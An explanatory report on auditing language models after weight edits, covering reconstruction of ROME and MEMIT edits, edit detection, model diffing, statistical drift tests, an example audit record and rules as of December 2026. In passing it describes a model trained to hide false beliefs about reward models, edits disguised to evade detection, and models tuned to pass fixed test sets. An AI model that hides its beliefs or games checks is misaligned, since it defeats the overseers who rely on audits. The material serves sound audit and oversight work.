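How much an auditor can tell depends mainly on what they can access. With the weights from before and after a change, an auditor can detect any edit and often work out which subjects a ROME or MEMIT edit concerned. With only the edited weights, detection is uncertain and works best when the auditor already knows the editing method. An auditor who can only query the model can tell that its answers have shifted, but not whether an edit, fine-tuning or a new system prompt caused the shift.

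### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different code. An auditor who records the code during the audit can later confirm that a file is the tested version without keeping a copy. If the auditor records a code for each matrix, comparing the codes also shows which matrices have changed.

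An auditor can't tell from a new file hash how much the model changed or whether the change matters. Saving the same weights in another file format also produces a new hash. The hash covers only the file, so the auditor has to record the system prompt and other settings separately. If a provider hosts the model, outsiders cannot use a hash to confirm which file the provider uses to answer their requests.

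To find out what changed, the auditor can subtract the old matrices from the new ones. In the two-dimensional ROME example, the difference is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1.4&1.6\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

As with any ROME edit, the difference has rank one, and its rows are multiples of $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1)$. Multiplying by $C$ therefore brings back the key:

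$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&1.6\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row is a multiple of the edited key, $(1, 1)$, so the auditor learns the key's direction but not its length. To find which name the key belongs to, the auditor can run candidate names through the original model and look for one whose key points in the same direction.

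MEMIT leaves the same trace. A standard matrix identity turns its formula into

$$\Delta = R\left(I + K_1^TC_0^{-1}K_1\right)^{-1}K_1^TC_0^{-1}$$

so every row of $\Delta C_0$ is a mixture of the edited keys. In the worked example, MEMIT's smaller change gives $(0.89,\ 0.89)$, which again points along $(1, 1)$.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, use this property to identify the subjects of a whole batch. They take the difference at the lowest edited layer, where its rank normally equals the number of edits, $N$. After multiplying by $C$, they extract the $N$ main directions of the result as the columns of a matrix $V$. They then put each candidate name into a generic sentence, read off its key $k$ from the original model, and compute

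$$\rho = \frac{\|V^Tk\|}{\|k\|}$$

This score is 1 if the key lies entirely within the edited directions and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. The auditor flags the $N$ names with the highest scores as possible subjects of the edits.

In tests on three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, the method found on average 93% to 100% of the subjects in batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The auditor does not need the editor's copy of $C$, since for MEMIT an estimate from 100 text samples worked about as well as one from 100,000. When Sun and colleagues compared only the two models' output scores, they found 43% to 96% of the subjects in batches of 100.

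The next step is to find out which fact about each subject changed. An edit makes the model very sure of its answer to the edited prompt, so the researchers compare the entropy $H$ of the next-token probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, before and after:

$$\text{score} = \frac{H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}}{H_{\text{after}}}$$

If the entropy after "Alice lives in" falls from 3 to 0.1 and the entropy after "Alice works as" falls from 3 to 2, the scores are 29 and 0.5, so the edit probably concerned where Alice lives. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the true prompt scored highest in 35% to 57% of cases and ranked in the top 20 in at least 94%. Results on zsRE were weaker, with the true prompt ranking first in at most 40% of cases.

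The original model then gives the old answer. This is a privacy risk if the edit was meant to remove someone's phone number, because anyone with both versions may be able to recover it. The same procedure could help an auditor check that an update contains only the corrections the provider announced.

### What blurs the trace

The auditor's candidate list has to include the right names. A single ROME edit lets the auditor recover one key direction, but a batch yields only mixtures of keys, which the auditor can't separate without candidates to test. Counting edits by the rank of the weight change can also give too low a number, because several facts about one politician share a key and together add only one to the rank. In GPT-2 XL the edited matrix has 1,600 rows, so the rank cannot show more than 1,600 edits.

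When an editor changes several layers, the lowest changed layer gives the clearest evidence. Changing it alters the keys in the layers above, so they no longer match the keys the auditor reads from the original model.

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it usually changes many matrices in many directions. If a provider fine-tunes a model after editing it, subtracting the original weights gives only the sum of both changes. A merged LoRA adapter produces a low-rank difference even if nobody edited a fact, so low rank is a reason to look for a fact edit but doesn't prove there was one. Sun and colleagues show that an editor can disguise the trace, so finding no trace does not rule out an edit.

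### When only the edited model is available

An auditor may have a downloaded model and no earlier version to compare it with. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can still tell edited facts from those the model learned in training. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods and kept the edits that worked. For each fact, they gave the model a rephrased prompt and recorded its last hidden state and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They trained the classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited.

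The F1 score combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. On unedited models, the score was between 46 and 50.

| Editor | F1 score, lowest to highest over two models and two datasets |
|---|---|
| ROME | 90.7–98.0 |
| MEMIT | 74.2–88.7 |
| MALMEN | 62.0–76.0 |
| MEND | 53.6–81.4 |

ROME edits stand out because they make the model unusually confident in the new answer. MEND also raises the model's confidence in answers that nobody edited, which makes its edits harder to detect. A classifier trained on an edited base model worked about as well on an edited, instruction-tuned version of that model, so an auditor could create training examples by editing a public base model. Classifiers were less reliable when the dataset changed. For MALMEN edits to GPT-2 XL, a classifier trained on zsRE scored only 6.8 on CounterFact.

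The auditor also has to know the editing method and which facts to check. Half of the facts in the test were edited, but in a real model almost none would be. Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 facts, of which 100 were edited, with a classifier that catches 90% of edits and wrongly flags 10% of other facts. It flags 90 edited facts and 9,990 unedited ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Such a classifier is useful for checking a short list of suspicious answers, but not for searching all the facts stored in a model.

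Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025) recover the answer that an edit put in without knowing which fact was edited. They insert an edited matrix into the model, feed in five meaningless tokens instead of a question, and train one layer until the model outputs that answer. They train on 600 edited matrices and test on matrices the model has not seen.

| Editor and model | Correct, relations seen in training | Correct, new relations |
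|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit escapes detection because its new answers are less dominant in the weights. For the other editors, the method recovers the new object, such as "Paris", but not the subject. A separate classifier chose the correct relation from 30 possibilities 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama-3-8B.

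These results are less useful in practice than they look, because all the training matrices were edited copies of the same original matrix. An auditor who can make 600 such copies probably has the original weights, and can find the edit by subtracting them from the edited weights.

### Can an edit be undone?

Youssef and colleagues also tried to remove ROME edits without knowing what they were. They used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. A ROME edit is often so large that it dominates the first few terms of this sum, so the researchers deleted those terms. At the best setting for each model, this restored the first token of the original answer in 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. They found the best setting by comparing the results with the original answers, which an auditor who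 didn't know the edit would not have.

The same deletion gives a rough test of whether a matrix was edited. The researchers deleted between zero and 15 terms and counted how many different continuations GPT-J gave for the same text. It gave an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The averages for Llama-3-8B were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36, so the test may not show whether a single model was edited.

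If the operator knows what the edit was, a second edit can change the fact back. In *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) reversed edits to CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Afterwards, the models ranked the true answer above the false one in 98.9% to 99.9% of cases, with both ROME and MEMIT.

Reversing an edit does not restore the earlier version of the model, as Gu and colleagues found with AlphaEdit. In the ROME paper's tests, unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer in only about 78% of CounterFact cases, and unedited GPT-J in about 84%. The reverse edit apparently strengthens the true fact beyond its original level. The effect is clearer with fine-tuning. After Caddeo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on a false fact and then on the true one, it gave the right answer for 99.3% of neighbouring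 subjects, compared with about 83% for the unedited model. CounterFact's neighbours share the edited subject's original answer, so the second round of fine-tuning probably spread that answer to them.

Four of the 1,000 ROME edits also ruined the model, and the reverse edits did not repair it. MEMIT caused no such failures. After one ROME edit, about the location of a place called Arthur, average perplexity was about 28,000, and the reversal raised it to 18 million. Caddeo and colleagues suspect that facts about places are unstable because they are linked to many other facts. The error in ROME's original code is a more likely cause, since all four prompts begin with a one-word subject ("Chicago", "Arthur", "Moscow" and "Bay").

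An operator who wants the audited version back should therefore restore a saved copy and check its hash.

### Finding changes in behaviour

An auditor who knows which matrix changed still knows little about what users will notice. To find out, the auditor can use model diffing, which searches for unpredicted differences between two versions of a model. Pope and colleagues did this with free text after ten ROME edits.

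Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look at the scores a model gives to every possible next token, which are called logits. Small changes in these scores can be visible long before they affect the text. If the probability of "chocolate" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the model will still almost never write the word, but its logit has risen by about 4.6. The method has four steps:

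1. Run both versions on the same ordinary texts, for example 1,000 web pages cut to their first 30 tokens. This gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the old version's logit from the new one's for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and show the auditor the most frequent ones.

The method needs the logits of both versions but not their weights, so an interface that returns only text is not enough. Both versions must also divide text into the same tokens.

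Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an earlier method that subtracts hidden states when both were tested on models fine-tuned on a narrow subject. Mixing general text into the training data made the task harder, but Diff Mining still did better at every mixture, including one with twice as much general text as narrow text. A language model acting as the auditor also described the training subject more accurately when it had the tokens from Diff Mining.

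A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Reward models score another model's answers during training, and one of the false beliefs was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is out of place. Diff Mining's list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and several chemical elements, and the Diff Mining researchers matched its tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

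That figure overstates how well an auditor would do, because the researchers already knew the beliefs when they matched the tokens. An auditor who saw only "math" or "Tech" would have had trouble guessing what the model believed about either. The choice of text also matters, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts.

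Kocher and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, so it is unclear how well Diff Mining would detect a ROME or MEMIT edit. Fine-tuning on a subject can make related tokens more likely in any text, while a fact edit acts mainly on texts that mention its subject. A sample of a thousand random web pages may never mention the Space Needle, and so could miss an edit about it. However, the drift towards Albania after ten ROME edits suggests that some fact edits could still be detected.

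### Comparing text alone

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. Both start with two versions' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations.

In the first method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group in a sentence such as "the new version uses more tables". The second method runs all the answers through another model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. The method then identifies features that are active more often for one version's answers.

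A language model checked each proposed difference on 500 new prompts. The researchers measured the share of prompts on which the difference appeared (frequency) and how often it pointed to the correct version when it did appear (accuracy). The two methods performed about equally well on both measures, but the first gave broader descriptions, while the second often picked out particular symbols.

The three comparisons show what such methods can find and what they miss:

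- **A model trained on risky financial advice.** Both methods noticed the harmful advice. Only the first noticed that average answers had shrunk from 496 to 68 tokens.
- **A model trained to assume that its user is a woman.** Neither method found this. The assumption almost never affected the answers to these prompts, and both methods reported side effects of the training instead, such as less detailed answers.
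- **Two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found undocumented changes in style. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The first case also shows why automatic comparison is useful. The description of the harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Someone who read the answers to 20 random prompts would have had about an even chance of seeing no harmful advice. Kempf and colleagues consider neither method sufficient for a safety audit on its own, partly because their measures cover only the differences a method reports, not the ones it misses.

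### Testing for a change through an interface

An auditor can ask a hosted model the same questions at two times and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. This is a two-sample test, the approach behind Model Equality Testing. The first sample can be the answers stored during the original audit, so the test works even if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

One way to do the test is to measure how much the two sets of answers differ, then pool the answers and split them at random into two sets many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the original sets, chance is an unlikely explanation.

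The number of answers needed depends on the size of the change. Suppose the auditor measures how often a model refuses a set of requests, and the rate changes from $p_1$ to $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers from each version.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Answers needed from each version |
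|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 196 |
| 90% | 89% | about 14,700 |
| 99% | 98% | about 2,300 |
| 99% | 98.9% | about 163,000 |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. The formula also assumes that every answer is an independent draw. Asking one question 2,300 times gives a precise refusal rate for that question, but no information about other questions.

An auditor who monitors a model continuously also faces a growing risk of false alarms. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, repeated on 20 days with new data each day, has a 64% chance of producing at least one. Sequential tests avoid this problem, and in 2025 Richter and others proposed one for detecting behavioural shift.

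A simple sequential test works like a series of bets. Suppose the audit established a refusal rate of 90%, and the auditor wants to know if it falls to 80%. The auditor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by $0.8/0.9 \approx 0.89$ after each refusal, and by $0.2/0.1 = 2$ after each answer that complies. If the rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.2}{0.1} = 1$$

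so the score has no tendency to grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the auditor continues. If the rate has really fallen to 80%, the score reaches 20 after around 70 answers on average.

### Approving updates in advance

All of these methods examine a change after someone has made it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an auditor can determine beforehand which updates would preserve an audited property. They focus on statistical parity, the gap between two groups in how often a model $f$ makes a positive decision:

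$$\mu = \left|\,\mathbb{P}[f(x)=1 \mid \text{group } 0] - \mathbb{P}[f(x)=1 \mid \text{group } 1]\,\right|$$

In Facchini's investment audit, the difference between elite and other founders in the share who received any money was a gap of this kind.

The provider gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the set of models the next version will come from. In weak auditing, the auditor must find one model in the set whose gap is as close as possible to the current model's. In strong auditing, the auditor must find every model in the set that preserves the gap, which would amount to a list of permitted updates.

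How many decisions this takes depends on the SP dimension, Ajarra and Basu's measure of how many different patterns of group treatment the models in the set can produce. For example, there are eight ways to say yes or no to two people from one group and one from the other, but only five possible gaps if the direction counts (−1, −½, 0, ½ and 1). Because many sets of decisions share the same gap, auditing the gap is never harder by this measure than learning to predict every decision.

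It can still be very hard. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the right gap, weak auditing takes a number of decisions at least proportional to the SP dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$. If the dimension is infinite, no number is enough. For a finite set of $M$ models and a failure risk of $\delta$, a sufficient number is proportional to

$$\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{8M}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 possible models and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.05, this expression is about 86,000. A million possible models raises it to only about 136,000, while halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the value. Strong auditing takes at least as many decisions, because the auditor must also ensure the list is complete.

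These bounds cover the worst case, and the difficulty comes from vouching for every model that a provider might choose. Measuring the gap in a single finished model takes only enough decisions from each group, whatever the model's design.

In experiments with small classifiers, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple statistical model with a neural network or a set of decision trees. With 1,000 decisions, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on criminal-justice data and 0.8 points on student data. They leave language models to future work. A language model has so many weights that the worst-case bound would probably be too high to be useful, so an auditor has more reason to test each finished update than to approve a broad class of updates in advance.

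## What would an audit tied to versions consist of, and what do the rules require?

An audit tied to versions identifies the version tested, states which changes invalidate the audit, and compares later versions with the tested one. Most of these steps are already separate practices in software security, medical regulation and model evaluation. None of the laws or official guidance covered here combines them for language models, and most would allow a small factual edit without a new test.

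### The procedure

An operator who edits a model, or an auditor who checks it, could work through seven steps:

1. Identify the version. Record a hash of the weights, the decoding settings, the system prompt, and any filters or document stores the model uses.
2. Record what changed, how, why, and who approved it.
3. Sort the change by risk, to decide how much to test.
4. Run a fixed set of test prompts on the new version, plus a fresh set that nobody used in developing the change.
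5. Search for differences that nobody predicted, for example by comparing free text.
6. Compare the results with those of the last fully audited version, not only with the version before.
7. Accept the new version, repeat part or all of the audit, or return to a saved earlier version.

Several of these steps appear in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a voluntary industry standard. Auditors following it confirm that a provider signs its weights and checks them before deployment, documents changes since the previous version, and uses security measurements when deciding whether to release a version or roll it back. For hosted models, Facchini recommends labeling every response with the version that produced it.

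Sorting changes by risk is the hardest step to define. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A new dangerous capability, or a large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to the parts around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing of requests, would require disclosure within a fixed period.

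A weight edit does not change those surrounding parts, so under this scheme it would count only if tests revealed a shift in capability, refusals or general behaviour. Because the operator would have to run the tests to learn whether they were necessary, a first sort has to rely on what the operator already knows, such as the purpose of the change, the editing method and what people use the model for.

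For the fixed test set, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, offers a simple statistic. Let $g(x)$ be the type of outcome that a version produces for request $x$, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. The drift between two versions is

$$D = \Pr_{x}\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

*RADE* applies this to consecutive versions. An audit should instead compare each new version with the audited one, because uncertainty adds up along a chain of comparisons. A value above zero shows the auditor which requests to inspect, but it is not necessarily a failure, since a change can be an improvement. The statistic misses changes in an answer's content, so the framework pairs it with a correctness check.

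### An example record for 50 edits

Suppose a city library runs an open model with 8 billion weights as a public enquiry service, and an auditor has tested version A in full. The library then corrects 50 outdated facts, including the prime minister's name, in one MEMIT batch. The record below is an example with hypothetical results and thresholds. No agreed thresholds exist for such a test, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open how to calibrate theirs.

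| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Audited version | A, full audit on 1 September 2026, weights hash 3f9a… |
| New version | B, weights hash c271… |
| Settings, system prompt, filter | Same hashes as in version A |
| Change | 50 facts about 50 different subjects, one MEMIT batch, five MLP layers |
| Purpose | Correct office-holders and addresses that have changed since training |
| Risk | Low for the facts themselves; medium overall, because anyone can use the service |
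| Next full audit | After 200 edits in total, after any other change to the weights, or on 1 September 2027 |

| Check of version B against version A | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, four wordings each, free answers | At least 180 of 200 correct | 186, pass |
| Questions that follow from the new facts | None, reported only | 14 of 50 correct |
| Facts about similar subjects, ten per edit | At most 10 of 500 answers change in substance | 7, pass |
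| Dangerous requests | None of 2,000 newly answered | 3, fail |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | At most 10 of 1,000 newly refused | 6, pass |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | Rises by at most 2% | 0.6%, pass |
| Free-text comparison on 500 prompts | No confirmed difference that affects safety | Shorter answers about politics, pass |

The edits worked for direct questions, but the model now answers three dangerous requests that version A refused. If it had still refused all 2,000 dangerous requests, the auditor could have ruled out a failure rate above 0.15% with 95% confidence. With three failures, the auditor can only rule out a rate above about 0.39%. An average would have hidden these failures, because the model also now refuses six harmless requests that version A answered, so total refusals rose by three. $D$ was 9 in 3,000, or 0.3%.

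Version B therefore fails, and the library keeps version A in service. The operator can apply the edits in smaller groups to find out which ones cause the failures, or supply the new facts through retrieval. Either choice creates another version that needs its own record. The operator can also ask the auditor to repeat the full refusal tests and judge how harmful the three answers are. A threshold of zero is strict, and another service might reasonably choose a looser one. It should set the threshold before anyone sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons to accept three failures.

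### What providers publish

An organisation that runs its own model can complete such a record, but a customer of a hosted model often cannot complete even the first step. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. The researchers looked for a named version that the developer had evaluated, an identifier for the version users are being served, and an explanation of which changes trigger re-evaluation or narrow earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers met the full standard.

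The researchers also ran four small tests on deployed models. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the service that hosted DeepSeek V3, the language of the request, and the date within a 30-day period. They could not tell what caused these differences because no public record tied the deployed systems to an evaluated version.

Abraham and Bucknall's separate scorecard of nine developers and seven hosts shows where safety results can't be traced to a version customers can call. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but customers can call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic was the only developer to name a fixed version that customers could also call, though some of the figures it reported were the highest across several internal versions.

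Both studies cover only public documents, so providers may keep better records internally. Publishing those records is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps older versions available, so an evaluator can later confirm that a deployed model is identical to the tested one.

### What the rules require in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a new check or report | Would 50 small factual edits trigger it? |
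|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Not yet, and usually not after the duties begin in 2027 and 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A modification by another company that uses over a third of the original training computation | No |
| New York City, hiring tools | A year since the last bias audit | No |
| California, frontier models | A new or substantially modified model | Probably not, but large developers set their own criteria |
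| US medical devices with an agreed change plan | A change outside the plan | Edits within the plan need its tests but no new submission |

The EU AI Act treats an AI system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, separately from the general-purpose model inside it. High-risk systems, which include hiring tools, must pass a conformity assessment against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

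Correcting a prime minister's name in a hiring tool would not normally affect the tool's compliance with the AI Act's requirements or change its intended purpose. But the requirements include accuracy and robustness, and nobody can tell whether an edit has affected those without comparing the versions before and after it. A provider could avoid the question by describing future fact edits, and the tests for them, in the first assessment. CERRE's think-tank report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that intended purpose is harder to determine for general-purpose and agentic systems.

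*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act but left this definition unchanged. The regulation also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An edit to a hiring tool therefore triggers no new assessment today.

Even after those dates, systems already on the market will have to comply only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs", except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change. The amendment does not define "significant". A small factual edit is unlikely to qualify, and the rule gives providers a reason to describe larger updates as minor.

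The amendment also affects companies that modify someone else's system. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns another system into a high-risk one, becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one.

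Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original computation, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models with systemic risk.

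Model editing uses far less compute than the lower threshold. MEMIT's run of 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 7.44 hours. Even at $10^{15}$ operations per second, the run would total about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than a thousandth of that threshold.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that changes by the original provider never create a new model under the guidelines, though the provider must keep its technical documentation up to date. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". That aim is fair, but a small modification can have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's edit to a Qwen model showed.

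New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. Facchini notes that the result serves as evidence for up to a year. An employer could edit the tool the day after the audit and still rely on the old result until it expires. The audit also covers only bias, so it would not reveal damage to factual answers or refusals.

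California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to require disclosure, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The law leaves much of that decision to the developer, and correcting 50 facts would probably not meet any threshold a developer chose. A developer could, however, adopt a rule that any measured change in refusals requires disclosure.

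The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to audits tied to versions, though only for medical devices. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer writes a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and that assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan describes.

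A device that uses a language model to explain drug interactions could, for example, have a plan for adding newly discovered interactions by model editing. Each edited version would have to pass the tests in the plan. An edit for another purpose would fall under the ordinary rules on device changes, which may require a new submission. The FDA would approve the method for testing each finished version, so it would not have to vouch in advance for every model the manufacturer might produce, the task that Ajarra and Basu found so demanding. This works best for a device with a narrow use, because it would be much harder to list the behaviours that every update to a general-purpose assistant must preserve.

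### Objections

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their proposal because version-aware audits cost money and slow updates. FINOS's *Foundation Model Versioning*, part of a risk framework for the financial industry, adds that running several versions at once strains infrastructure. Batching reduces the cost by letting the library's 50 edits share one record, and staff need to read only the changed answers and refusals. If the operator stores version A's answers, it needs to rerun that version only for fresh prompts. Aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though Abraham and Bucknall do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

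Providers may also object that a record of changes would expose trade secrets. Publishing a hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, but a description of a change can be more sensitive, especially if it concerns a security weakness. California lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive information from their reports, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A provider could also show the full record to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

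Contracts also make it harder to check a provider's record. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that may discourage outside tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing, perhaps only if testers disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

The objection about test sets is harder to answer because, although a fixed set makes versions comparable, a provider can tune its model to pass that set while behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private prompts, but concede that neither would eliminate the problem. Rotation also requires access to the audited version, because an auditor who sees a failure on a new prompt cannot otherwise tell whether the edit caused it.

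Frequent tests can also produce more alerts than anyone will read. The library's record has six checks with thresholds, so weekly releases would mean 312 checks a year. If each check had a 5% risk of a false alarm, staff would see about 16 a year and might start to ignore alerts. At a 1% risk they would see about three, but the checks would need more prompts to detect the same change. The operator can limit the problem by letting only the most serious checks block a release and logging the results of the others for the next full audit.

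### Re-testing on a schedule or on change

Auditing on a schedule requires no notice from the provider and no judgement about which changes matter. It can also catch the combined effect of many edits that each passed their own tests. But the model can change between audits. If it changes once, at a random time between yearly audits, the old result describes the wrong version for six months on average. Yearly audits could have tested at most two of the ten releases that DeepSeek served under the name deepseek-chat.

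Re-testing after each change closes that gap if the auditor knows about the change. An operator that edits its own model always knows when it has changed. A customer of a hosted model depends on the provider for this information, so Facchini recommends tying re-audits to changes and requiring providers to announce them. Facchini also advises regulators to audit whole classes of models. That would help with biases that many models share, such as the preference for elite founders, but it would not reveal damage from one operator's edits.

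The two approaches fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. The Cloud Security Alliance does this, calling for an independent assessment at least once a year and further audits after significant changes, such as updates or retraining. The library could compare versions after every batch of edits and commission a full audit after 200 edits or a year, whichever came first. If it used a hosted model instead, it would also need a short weekly test of refusals, because the provider might change the model without notice.
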